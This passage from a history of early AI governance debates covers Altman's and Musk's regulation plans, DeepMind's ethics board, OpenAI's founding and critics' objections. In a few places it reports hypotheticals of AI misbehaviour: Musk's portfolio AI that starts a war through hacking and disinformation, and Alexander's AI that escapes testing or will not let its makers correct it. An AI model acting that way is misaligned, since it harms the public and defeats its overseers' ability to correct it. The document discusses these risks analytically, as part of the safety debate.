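Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the two posts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on the 2015 grants. The others included Luke Muehlhauser, who had written with Bostrom, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. So the calls for research and for regulation came partly from the same small group.

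### The regulation letter

Later that month, according to Musk, Altman asked him to help draft an open letter to the US government about AI, and the two began approaching influential people in the industry for signatures. In April Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote to Musk that he had heard from several sources about a letter to the president calling for regulation. Musk replied that regulation "may very well accelerate AI in the long term". He argued that without the public confidence that oversight brings, an AI might do great harm and governments might then ban the research altogether. Five days after contacting Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of DeepMind's oversight board. Musk's lawyers later alleged that the board was a façade meant to slow regulation.

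On 25 May, four days after Musk's visit to the White House, Altman wrote to him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a laboratory, which became OpenAI that December, and promised that the lab would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles emails from the lawsuit and from OpenAI's own releases.

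Altman returned to the letter on 24 June, in an email that became evidence at the trial in 2026. The letter is the fifth and last item in the email, as reproduced in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Altman wrote that the right plan was to release the letter after the laboratory got going, with a message along the lines that "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off the list of signatories, and suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

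The delay reversed the order in Altman's March post, which put the rules before the machine. The emails are consistent with two explanations. He may have thought that people would take a call for limits more seriously from someone who would have to obey them, or he may have wanted the founders of a new laboratory to secure a place in their field before proposing its rules.

Musk's lawyers wrote that the letter Altman had approached Musk about came out on 28 October 2015 with more than eleven thousand signatures, including those of Musk, Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They repeated the date in a second complaint, filed in federal court in August 2024 and reposted in HackerNoon's *Elon Musk alleges OpenAI was a bait and switch scheme*. But they seem to be describing the January letter, to which Russell and colleagues attached their research priorities. On FLI's website, that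 letter carries the date 28 October 2015 and has 11,251 signatures. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, had announced it on 11 January, two months before Altman approached Musk about the other letter. The January letter is not addressed to the US government and does not ask for regulation.

The regulation letter seems never to have appeared. Musk's lawyers had a strong reason to produce it if it existed, because it would have supported their account of what Altman had promised, but they cited the wrong document. In 2026 an advisory jury found for OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

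### The speech to the governors

Musk made his next prominent appeal to politicians on 15 July 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. He told the governors that regulators usually act only after something bad has happened and the public has demanded a response, and that this would be too late with AI.

AI took up only a small part of the hour-long session, according to Fortune (2017). Musk predicted that robots would do "everything, bar nothing", but was more worried about AI in computer networks that could have an incentive to harm people. He imagined a system told to increase the value of an investment portfolio. It might buy shares in defence companies and then start a war through hacking and disinformation, including fake news, forged emails and false press releases. The example has the same form as his spam filter example of 2014,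 but this time he also described how the machine would do the harm, with methods that people were already using in 2017. "I'm against overregulation for sure", he said, but he wanted governments to start regulating AI "pronto".

Several AI experts were exasperated. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, replied on Twitter with one word, "Sigh". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told the website TechCrunch that a regulation either changes somebody's behaviour or has no purpose, and asked which behaviour Musk wanted to change. He suggested that Musk start with self-driving Teslas if he wanted to discuss rules.

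### Objections and answers

Brooks's question was fair, because Musk had still not proposed a specific rule. Musk answered such objections by saying that governments should begin by learning about AI. Korosec (2017) put this position in the headline of her August article, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. This is a reasonable first step, and a government that had taken it in 2015 would have been better prepared for what followed. But a body that only studies AI does not restrain anyone, so on its own it would not have prevented the disasters Musk described.

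Altman's list holds up better against the objection. Regular demonstrations to regulators would have been a real change for companies such as DeepMind, but it was hard to say which companies the rule covered. Altman wrote of those "working on SMI development", and a company could escape that definition by describing its aims differently. He came close to a better definition in a footnote, where he suggested watching computing power to guess when superhuman AI would arrive. He compared it with a brain of about 100 trillion synapses whose neurons fire five times a second, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ signals per second. California's 2025 law on advanced AI later used computing power as a legal threshold. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which engineers can estimate whatever a company says about its goals. In 2015, however, nobody could have known where to set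 such a threshold, or how closely computing power would track what a system could do. Brooks was right that the stricter rules had nothing definite to apply to yet, but his argument is much weaker against a duty to report.

Another worry was that regulation would slow American companies and let another country develop advanced AI first. Altman answered that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome US companies' huge head start and density of talent, and that he wanted every government to adopt similar rules anyway. This answer works only if the rules are light and the lead is long. Air-gapped development with human approval of every improvement would be a heavy burden, and Altman did not say how to get other governments to impose it. He also did not mention another country when he wrote to Musk in May. The competitor he had in mind was Google, and an American law would have bound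 Google and its American rivals equally.

People also objected that rules restrain only those who obey them. Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", mainly through its effect on funding. He reasoned that most venture investors and large technology companies do not want to break major laws, so a group that ignored the rules would struggle to pay for its work. Public funding would help those who complied. He admitted that a lone inventor in a garage might succeed, but thought a well-funded group of very smart people was more likely to.

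This was a good argument about companies, and it became stronger as advanced AI grew more expensive, but it fails for governments. Altman expected that a government that became serious about superhuman AI would probably have more resources than any private company. Such a government would not need venture capital and could exempt its own laboratories from its own law. His only proposal for that case was to look for secret projects.

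In his reply to Hassabis, Musk suggested instead that a lack of early rules could itself hurt research by leading to an accident and then a ban. If so, developers would have a selfish reason to support regulation. His argument is hard to test because it depends on how the public would react to a disaster that has not happened, but it explains how Musk could call for regulation and, within months, help start an AI laboratory without seeing a conflict.

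### What became of Altman's points

By late 2026 observation had made the most progress, through state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, imposes similar duties and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Congress had not created the federal agency that Altman wanted. In July 2026 Hassabis, whom Musk had once had to persuade of the case for regulation, called for a regulatory body himself. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. The industry would pay for it,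 technical experts would staff it, and it would answer to the US government.

The development safeguards came closest to becoming law in 2024, through an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required the makers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. That argument was consistent with Altman's 2015 plan, which was also addressed to national governments, but the bill included the kind of outside review he had proposed. Amodei's company, Anthropic, first asked for changes. After the legislature made some of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

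The two companies differed again over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European ones. Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI and a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, accused the company of using intimidation to weaken the bill while legislators were still debating it. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Calvin also alleged that OpenAI used its legal fight with Musk as a pretext to go after critics, including Encode, which the company implied Musk was secretly funding. Opposition to the New York law continued after Hochul signed it. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, worked against the congressional candidacy of Alex Bores, the law's main sponsor.

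No legislature adopted Altman's operating rules, and the industry moved in the opposite direction, with developers now competing to sell systems that act in the world on their users' behalf. His funding proposal fared a little better. SB 53 provides for the design of a public computing cluster for research, but does not reserve it for groups that follow safety rules. The closest thing to the long-term framework is a set of policy ideas that OpenAI published in April 2026. Altman compared them to the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's 1930s reform programme, while critics called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

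By the summer of 2026, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all published calls for some form of regulation, and this brought a new objection. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Critics therefore fear regulatory capture, in which rules meant to make AI safer end up protecting the largest companies from competition. In 2015 Altman had assumed that start-ups would comply and asked only that the rules cause "minimal drag on innovation".

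## The case for building AI carefully under company oversight

Altman and Musk wanted regulation, but that required a willing government, and Musk left his meeting with Obama doubting that he would get one. By then both men were moving towards a view that DeepMind's founders had reached some years before. They thought somebody would build AGI regardless of the warnings, so it was better for people who took the danger seriously to build it, and to agree in advance on limits that would hold them to their good intentions.

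*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of these years, describes DeepMind's three founders as sure that they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three, saw no contradiction in this. He expected huge benefits from AI and did not want to stop or pause it, saying, "The goal is to mitigate the downsides."

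The claim that AI is coming anyway is not enough to justify a careful laboratory building it. Such a laboratory makes the world safer if it gets ahead of careless ones and stays there, or if they copy its precautions. It may make things worse if its main effect is to give them another competitor to race. The laboratory also has to keep to its limits when breaking them would be most profitable, and the people who enforce a company's own limits often work for it or have money in it. So the case depended heavily on who sat on the new oversight bodies and what they could forbid.

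### DeepMind's oversight board

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, he changed his mind when the largest technology companies began bidding for researchers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students put themselves up for auction. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out, and the three stopped the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google.

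Google and Facebook were soon trying to buy DeepMind. Its founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI the company produced. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but would not agree to these conditions. Google accepted them and bought DeepMind for $650 million in January 2014.

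Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms and that DeepMind chose it partly because of the promised board. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's March 2026 history of DeepMind, gives more weight to two other reasons. It says that Google could credibly promise enough computing power, and that Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The accounts are compatible, since Tallinn said the board was part of the reason. He also said he had not taken part in the negotiations.

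The public learned of the board from a leak. On 26 January 2014 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had agreed to an ethics board to make sure nobody abused the technology. Another early report, *Googles deepmind acquisition might be about search not robots*, described a joint board of the two companies that would set rules for how Google could use DeepMind's work.

More detail came out only five years later, when Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that the companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. A second source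 said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the panel.

If these sources were right, the founders had won an unusual concession from Google. But the contract restrained Google, and the founders' seats on the board meant that DeepMind would partly be overseeing itself. The board's main power was also over AGI, which did not exist. When a reporter raised the subject in 2014, Hassabis laughed and answered, "We're still playing Atari games currently", as quoted by 9to5Google. The board had no obvious say in the work that might lead to AGI.

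Mallaby is more negative about what the founders got. He told Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* that the sale terms had included an oversight committee separate from Google's leadership, and that Google "kind of reneged on the deal". From 2016 Hassabis was secretly pressing Google for the independent board he thought he had already secured. Hodson's and Mallaby's accounts could both be true if DeepMind had a contract covering some future AGI but never got the independent people who were supposed to apply it.

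Outsiders could not check any of this because Google and DeepMind would not name the board's members. Within days of the sale, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on a board, and whether this was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity. They noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies the month before.

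At an event in London in 2015, a reporter, Mizroch, asked Suleyman about the board. Suleyman would not describe its members, how Google chose them, how the board would work or what powers it had (Mizroch, 2015, *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*). When Mizroch asked why this was secret, Suleyman replied, "That's what I said to Larry", meaning Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive. He added that "fundamentally we remain a corporation". He promised to make the board public in due course, and said that three or four people at Google were then working on the ethics of AI.

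Google had experience running a public panel. In 2014 it appointed experts to advise it on the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove links about them. That council published its membership and held open meetings. Lucid.AI, a much smaller company in Texas, had a six-person ethics board whose membership was also public.

At a press conference in January 2016, The Guardian asked Hassabis about the board. He said that it had met and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and discussed confidential matters. He added that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members, and that nothing worth announcing had happened. Bostrom later defended the company's silence by arguing that it was more important for a body concerned with the long term to be good than to be quick. That is a fair defence of slowness, but secrecy is harder to defend,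 because a board whose members, powers and decisions are all unknown can reassure only people who already trust the company.

The founders may also have wanted different things from the board. Bostrom thought it was meant to address long-term risk. Suleyman told the London audience that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". According to the *Book review*, he had been the DeepMind leader most eager to make Google accept a board.

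### The meeting at SpaceX

The best-documented meeting of the board took place in the offices of Elon Musk, who had tried to stop DeepMind's sale to Google. Musk had met Hassabis in 2012 and invested $5 million in DeepMind, mainly to keep an eye on it. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, writes that when Musk heard of Google's plans, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to put together a rival bid. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in a closet and talked to Hassabis on Skype for an hour. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry."

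At one of his birthday parties in Napa Valley, Musk told Page, an old friend, that machines might replace people or wipe them out unless somebody built in safeguards. Page asked why that would matter if the machines were more intelligent, or even conscious, since it would only be the next stage of evolution. He accused Musk of favouring his own species. Isaacson dates the argument to 2013, but Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, date it to the summer of 2015. The earlier date would help explain why Musk fought the sale, and the later one would put the argument a few weeks before the board met. They may well have argued about this more than once, since Musk often stayed at Page's house and kept raising the subject.

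The board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room beside Musk's office. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Musk, who was a member, decided that the board was "basically bullshit", in Isaacson's paraphrase, and Isaacson writes that it never met again.

There is no sign that the members reached a decision, and Hassabis's remarks the following January suggest that they had not. One likely reason is that he saw the board as a place to brief people rather than to hold votes. Another is that Musk and Page could hardly have agreed on what the board was meant to prevent, since Musk would consider machines taking over from humanity the worst possible outcome, while Page might consider it progress.

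Mallaby describes what happened next from Hassabis's side. Hassabis believed that the safest way to build AGI was to bring the best researchers together in a single team, which would have no rival to race against. He sometimes talked of a secluded research centre like the one in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb. Four months after the meeting, Musk and Hoffman were among the funders of a competitor. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in the *Book review*, that Hassabis had invited them in good faith and that they "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

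Altman had already proposed the new laboratory to Musk in May, and Musk had agreed to a detailed plan in June, seven weeks before he met with DeepMind's board. In Isaacson's account, the useless meeting drove Musk to Obama and then to Altman, but that order is wrong if the August date is correct. The dates strengthen Hassabis's complaint against Musk, because Musk was helping to oversee a company while planning to compete with it. They are weaker evidence against Hoffman, whose name does not appear in Altman's emails from May and June.

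The episode also showed how hard it was to find outsiders for a company's oversight board. Members needed to understand the technology and care about its dangers. Few people did both in 2015, and some of the richest of them wanted to build AI themselves.

### How OpenAI began

Altman believed that nobody could stop AI, so he wanted to keep Google from building it first. On 25 May 2015, he emailed Musk to ask about "a Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator. He thought the project could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers and pay them as a start-up would, while a non-profit held the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

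Hassabis had also used the Manhattan Project comparison, but for the opposite purpose. There is no race if everyone works on a single project, but starting a second project creates one.

Altman's plan of 24 June, preserved in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and thought the safest. Safety was to be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

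Under Altman's plan, the researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, whose value did not depend on what the laboratory built, so nobody would get rich by releasing something too soon. The team's leader probably would not sit on the governing board. But Altman did not explain why five wealthy founders and investors should decide what was good for the world, and the plan gave nobody else a way to overrule them.

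By October he had suggested a more specific safeguard in an email. He wanted a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, a phrase that recalls the rule that two officers must turn their keys before a missile can launch. Altman and Musk would be its first two members, and might add three more over the following year. Musk replied that governance was critical, and that he did not want to pay for something that went in "the wrong direction". Altman's email became a trial exhibit in 2026, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises it.

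The next version, on 20 November, moved the power of second approval to the ordinary board of directors. Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, whom they were recruiting from Google as research director, would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Musk objected to the link with Y Combinator and thought that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably work better, but he did not comment on the release rule.

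A rule in the bylaws and in employees' contracts is firmer than a promise in a blog post. But requiring a second approval protects people only if the approvers are independent. Here they would be the laboratory's two chairmen, its head of research and two people those three had chosen. The rule also covered only release. According to Bostrom's argument, a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous during testing, before there was any release to approve.

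Musk wanted to call the laboratory Freemind, to contrast it with what he described as DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He told Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief". The figure under discussion was $100 million, but on 22 November Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not.

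OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company that aimed to develop AI for the good of everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Sutskever was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The donors included Altman, Musk, Brockman, Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

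The announcement does not include the second key or the word "safety", which was prominent in Altman's June plan. It says that AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", and that it would be important to have a leading institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Musk had told Altman three days earlier that the whole point of the release was to attract talent, which probably explains the cheerful tone. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the copy that FLI put on its website the same day, says the founders want AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's own page now ends at "as possible", without that small hedge.

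The race that Hassabis had hoped to avoid began before OpenAI's launch was public. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding member's salary and asked them to promise to ignore all other offers. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that without the best people in the world OpenAI would "get whipped". He wanted a significant result within six to nine months to show that the laboratory was serious.

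Musk could answer that the hurry was justified because he thought a victory for DeepMind would be a disaster. In a 2023 interview that Fortune (2023) quotes, he said that Google then had "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world" and that the man in charge of it did not care about safety. But DeepMind's founders also considered themselves careful. When each side sees the other as reckless, both will hurry to build AI because they want it built carefully. Musk seems to have felt some unease. When he asked the head of the chip-maker Nvidia for an early supercomputer that April, he described OpenAI's aim as safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

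### Would many AIs be safer than one?

DeepMind's board was meant to keep AGI under the control of a few trustworthy people. Musk and Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, thought no small group could be trusted that much, and wanted to give the technology to everybody once they had it.

Isaacson traces the idea to a dinner in Palo Alto, where the two discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They favored many independent systems because they thought competing systems would act as checks on one another. Musk compared the plan to Linux, the free operating system that no single company controls. He also wanted AI to be an extension of individual people's wills, so that it would be less likely to develop goals of its own.

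When Sam Altman and Elon Musk launched OpenAI, the journalist Steven Levy asked them whether "Dr. Evil" could use their work too. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. He said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

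This is the old case for dividing power, and it works under three conditions. The AIs have to be roughly equal in power, or the others won't be able to check the strongest. Defending against an attack can't be much harder than making one. And the AIs have to do what their owners want, because having many AIs is no safeguard if nobody controls them.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, attacked the last condition six days after the launch. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, imagines a group of rich and clever people in 1920 who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anybody can make from the parts of a Model T car, and post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but a small mistake in building the bomb destroys half the planet, and everyone is dead within a week.

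Alexander wrote that if AI research is open, the most careless person in the world sets the pace. He imagined a race between two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and is willing to test hers for years. Dr. Amoral wants to finish first and skips the testing, so he is bound to be faster. Dr. Good can win only if most of the talented researchers join her and she gets far ahead. If she publishes as she goes, she loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral downloads her work and switches it on while she is still checking it.

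He accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. But he expected a "hard takeoff", a leap from modest to superhuman ability in perhaps weeks, which would leave no time for many equal AIs to coexist. He argued that getting from cows to hominids with spears took evolution about twenty million years, while getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more, so the whole range of human achievement must lie within a narrow band of intelligence. The step from spears to nuclear weapons is weak evidence for this, because human brains changed little in that time and most of the difference came from knowledge that people accumulated and passed on. His argument about control was stronger. He wrote that when Google Maps sends a driver towards a cliff, Google quietly corrects the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not let them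 correct it.

Alexander was also too quick to dismiss the danger that worried Altman and Musk. He thought a government would break up any company that grew too strong, and that even if Google took over the world, it would not be nearly as bad as human extinction. But a permanent seizure of power would itself be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. Openness reduces that risk but raises the risk of losing control. How the two risks compare depends on how fast the change comes, which nobody knew.

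His essay reached OpenAI's leaders within about two weeks. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a link to it and wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever replied the same morning.

Sutskever restated Alexander's argument accurately and did not dispute it. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it came closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruiting for the time being. Musk replied, "Yup".

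This was a large retreat from what Altman had told Levy three weeks earlier, although OpenAI did not keep it entirely secret. In March Brockman drafted a reply to a Wired fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He still hoped that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check. Musk approved the wording.

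Sutskever's reply answered Alexander's objection but undermined the founders' main argument. If the laboratory stops publishing as it approaches AGI, one organisation will control AGI at first, which is what Altman and Musk had set out to prevent. The public would have to rely on that organisation to recognise when to stop publishing, and then to share the benefits fairly. Alexander had ended by hoping that OpenAI had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman's second key was such a process, but it would have left the decision with the same few people.

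### The Partnership on AI

Outside critics could not easily judge arrangements inside a single company. Five of the largest developers took a more public approach on 28 September 2016, when Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society at IBM's offices in New York. It grew out of about a year of conversations among their research scientists, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*.

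Several of those scientists had taken part in the safety campaign of 2015. Conn (2016) names Suleyman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as the first co-chairs. The other company representatives were Yann LeCun of Facebook, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, Greg Corrado of Google and Francesca Rossi, now of IBM. Rossi's project had won one of the larger 2015 grants, and Suleyman, Horvitz and LeCun had signed the January letter.

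The Partnership's stated purposes were to study and formulate best practices, advance the public's understanding of AI, and provide an open platform for discussing its effects on society. It planned to publish research under an open licence on subjects such as ethics, privacy and the reliability of the technology. The founders would also share some power with outsiders. They promised to invite academics, non-profits and specialists in policy and ethics to join the board, according to TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016).

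The Partnership on AI's website listed eight tenets, which McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016) describes as tenets of responsible development. Among other things, members undertook to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible, make its workings understandable to people, and oppose uses that would violate human rights or international conventions. These aims were so general that a company could claim to meet them whatever it built. None set a test a system had to pass before release, or named a kind of system members would not develop.

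In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) spoke of "new models of open collaboration and accountability". The Partnership was indeed more open than DeepMind's board, whose members he still had not named. He said that the Partnership would complement that board, not replace it. Accountability was weaker, because the Partnership could recommend practices but not make members adopt them, and it had no right to inspect a laboratory or delay a product. If the contract that Hodson described was as strong as his source believed, it would have given a few unnamed people legal power over one company's most dangerous technology, whereas the Partnership gave a much larger and more visible group only influence.

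The founders of the Partnership on AI had reasons to prefer company oversight. Kaufman (2016), in *Tech Behemoths Establish Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that they meant it to address public concern about increasingly capable machines and their own worries about government regulation. Hern (2016), in *'Partnership on AI' formed by Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft*, noted that it "does not intend" to lobby governments. Public standards could still make a law seem less necessary, even without lobbying.

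Membership was voluntary, and neither Apple nor OpenAI was among the founding members. OpenAI's own founders had set it up so that no large company would control AI, but it already needed one to supply its computing, and it was arranging a deal with Microsoft, a founding member. On 16 September Altman had sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, and OpenAI would advise Microsoft on what to offer its cloud customers.

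## The case against the warnings

Yann LeCun of Facebook and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed the January letter and helped to launch the Partnership on AI, but neither shared Musk's fears. Many other AI researchers also thought the warnings were mistaken or badly timed. Some said that human-level AI was too far off to worry about, or that nobody yet knew how to make it safe. Others said that an intelligent machine would not want to dominate anyone. These researchers also worried that the warnings might cut the field's funding or draw attention away from harms that existing AI was causing.

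### The dinner in Palo Alto

On 19 November 2014, about four weeks after Musk's remark about summoning the demon, Mark Zuckerberg invited him to dinner at his home in Palo Alto. Two leading researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives joined them. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, was the first to report the dinner. He writes that the Facebook group tried and failed to convince Musk he was wrong. LeCun, who was there, remembered Musk saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

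A few weeks later Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving cars. This was consistent with his warnings, which were about machines that could outthink people, though he was recruiting from the field he had just compared to summoning demons. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the dinner in detail with Metz. LeCun explained his own views in public many times over the next three years.

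### Too far off to work on

Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain project and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known objection. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and overpopulation might then kill many of them, but it was not productive to work on that now. Ng allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said that was "just so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". OphilaDros quotes him at length in the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI").

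Ng was making one claim about when AGI would arrive and another about what researchers could usefully do. Either could be true without the other. For example, engineers might expect AGI in a century and still find good problems to start on.

LeCun agreed with him about dates. Business Insider asked LeCun what obstacles stood in the way of human-like AI, and he answered, "We have no idea" (*Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*). The main one he could see was that machines still learned from labelled examples, while babies and animals also learn without being told what things are. He thought the talking software in the film *Her* was decades away. Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, quotes him as saying in April 2017 that the field was still "quite far" from AGI. But if LeCun did not know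 what the obstacles were, he could not be sure how long they would last. Metz notes that two weeks before DeepMind unveiled a machine able to beat a professional at the board game Go, LeCun thought it unlikely that anyone had one.

The critics also doubted that progress would be explosive. LeCun told IEEE Spectrum that the first part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off, looks a lot like an exponential. He said that progress that seemed exponential would very likely run into some physical, economic or social limit. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, tested the idea of runaway intelligence against Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and against the fact that many problems associated with human intelligence are NP-complete (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). Nobody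 knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. If the best method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, a computer twice as fast can manage only size *n* + 1 in the same time. A machine that kept making itself faster might therefore gain very little ability each time.

Both arguments suggest that an intelligence explosion would end, but not that it would end near the human level. People face the same NP-complete problems and use approximate answers, so a machine would only need better approximations to outdo people.

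Stuart Russell, who replied to the critics more often than anyone, did not dispute that superintelligence might be far away. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) argued again for starting early, because the hardest questions might take decades to answer. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, wrote that if people should ignore a catastrophe because it is more than 25 years away, they should ignore climate change too.

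This is a good answer about dates, but it does not address Ng's other claim. Climate scientists know which gases to measure and what would reduce them, and nobody had comparable knowledge of a superintelligence. In *The AI Wars*, Conn (2015) describes a symposium that December where Ng repeated his point, this time using travel to the star system Alpha Centauri instead of Mars. Shane Legg of DeepMind replied that early safety research would provide a framework for moving in a good direction as machines became smarter. Ng said he was glad others studied the ethics of AI, although he did not want to spend his own time on it. So he no longer seemed to think the work was pointless. Whether he had been right about 2015 depends on what the first safety researchers achieved.

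The Mars comparison also assumes that people would have time to react. A colony would visibly fill up over generations, and the colonists could respond as it happened. Waiting would be reasonable if AI became dangerous that slowly, but if Bostrom was right about the intelligence explosion, people might have no time to react.

### Would an intelligent machine want power?

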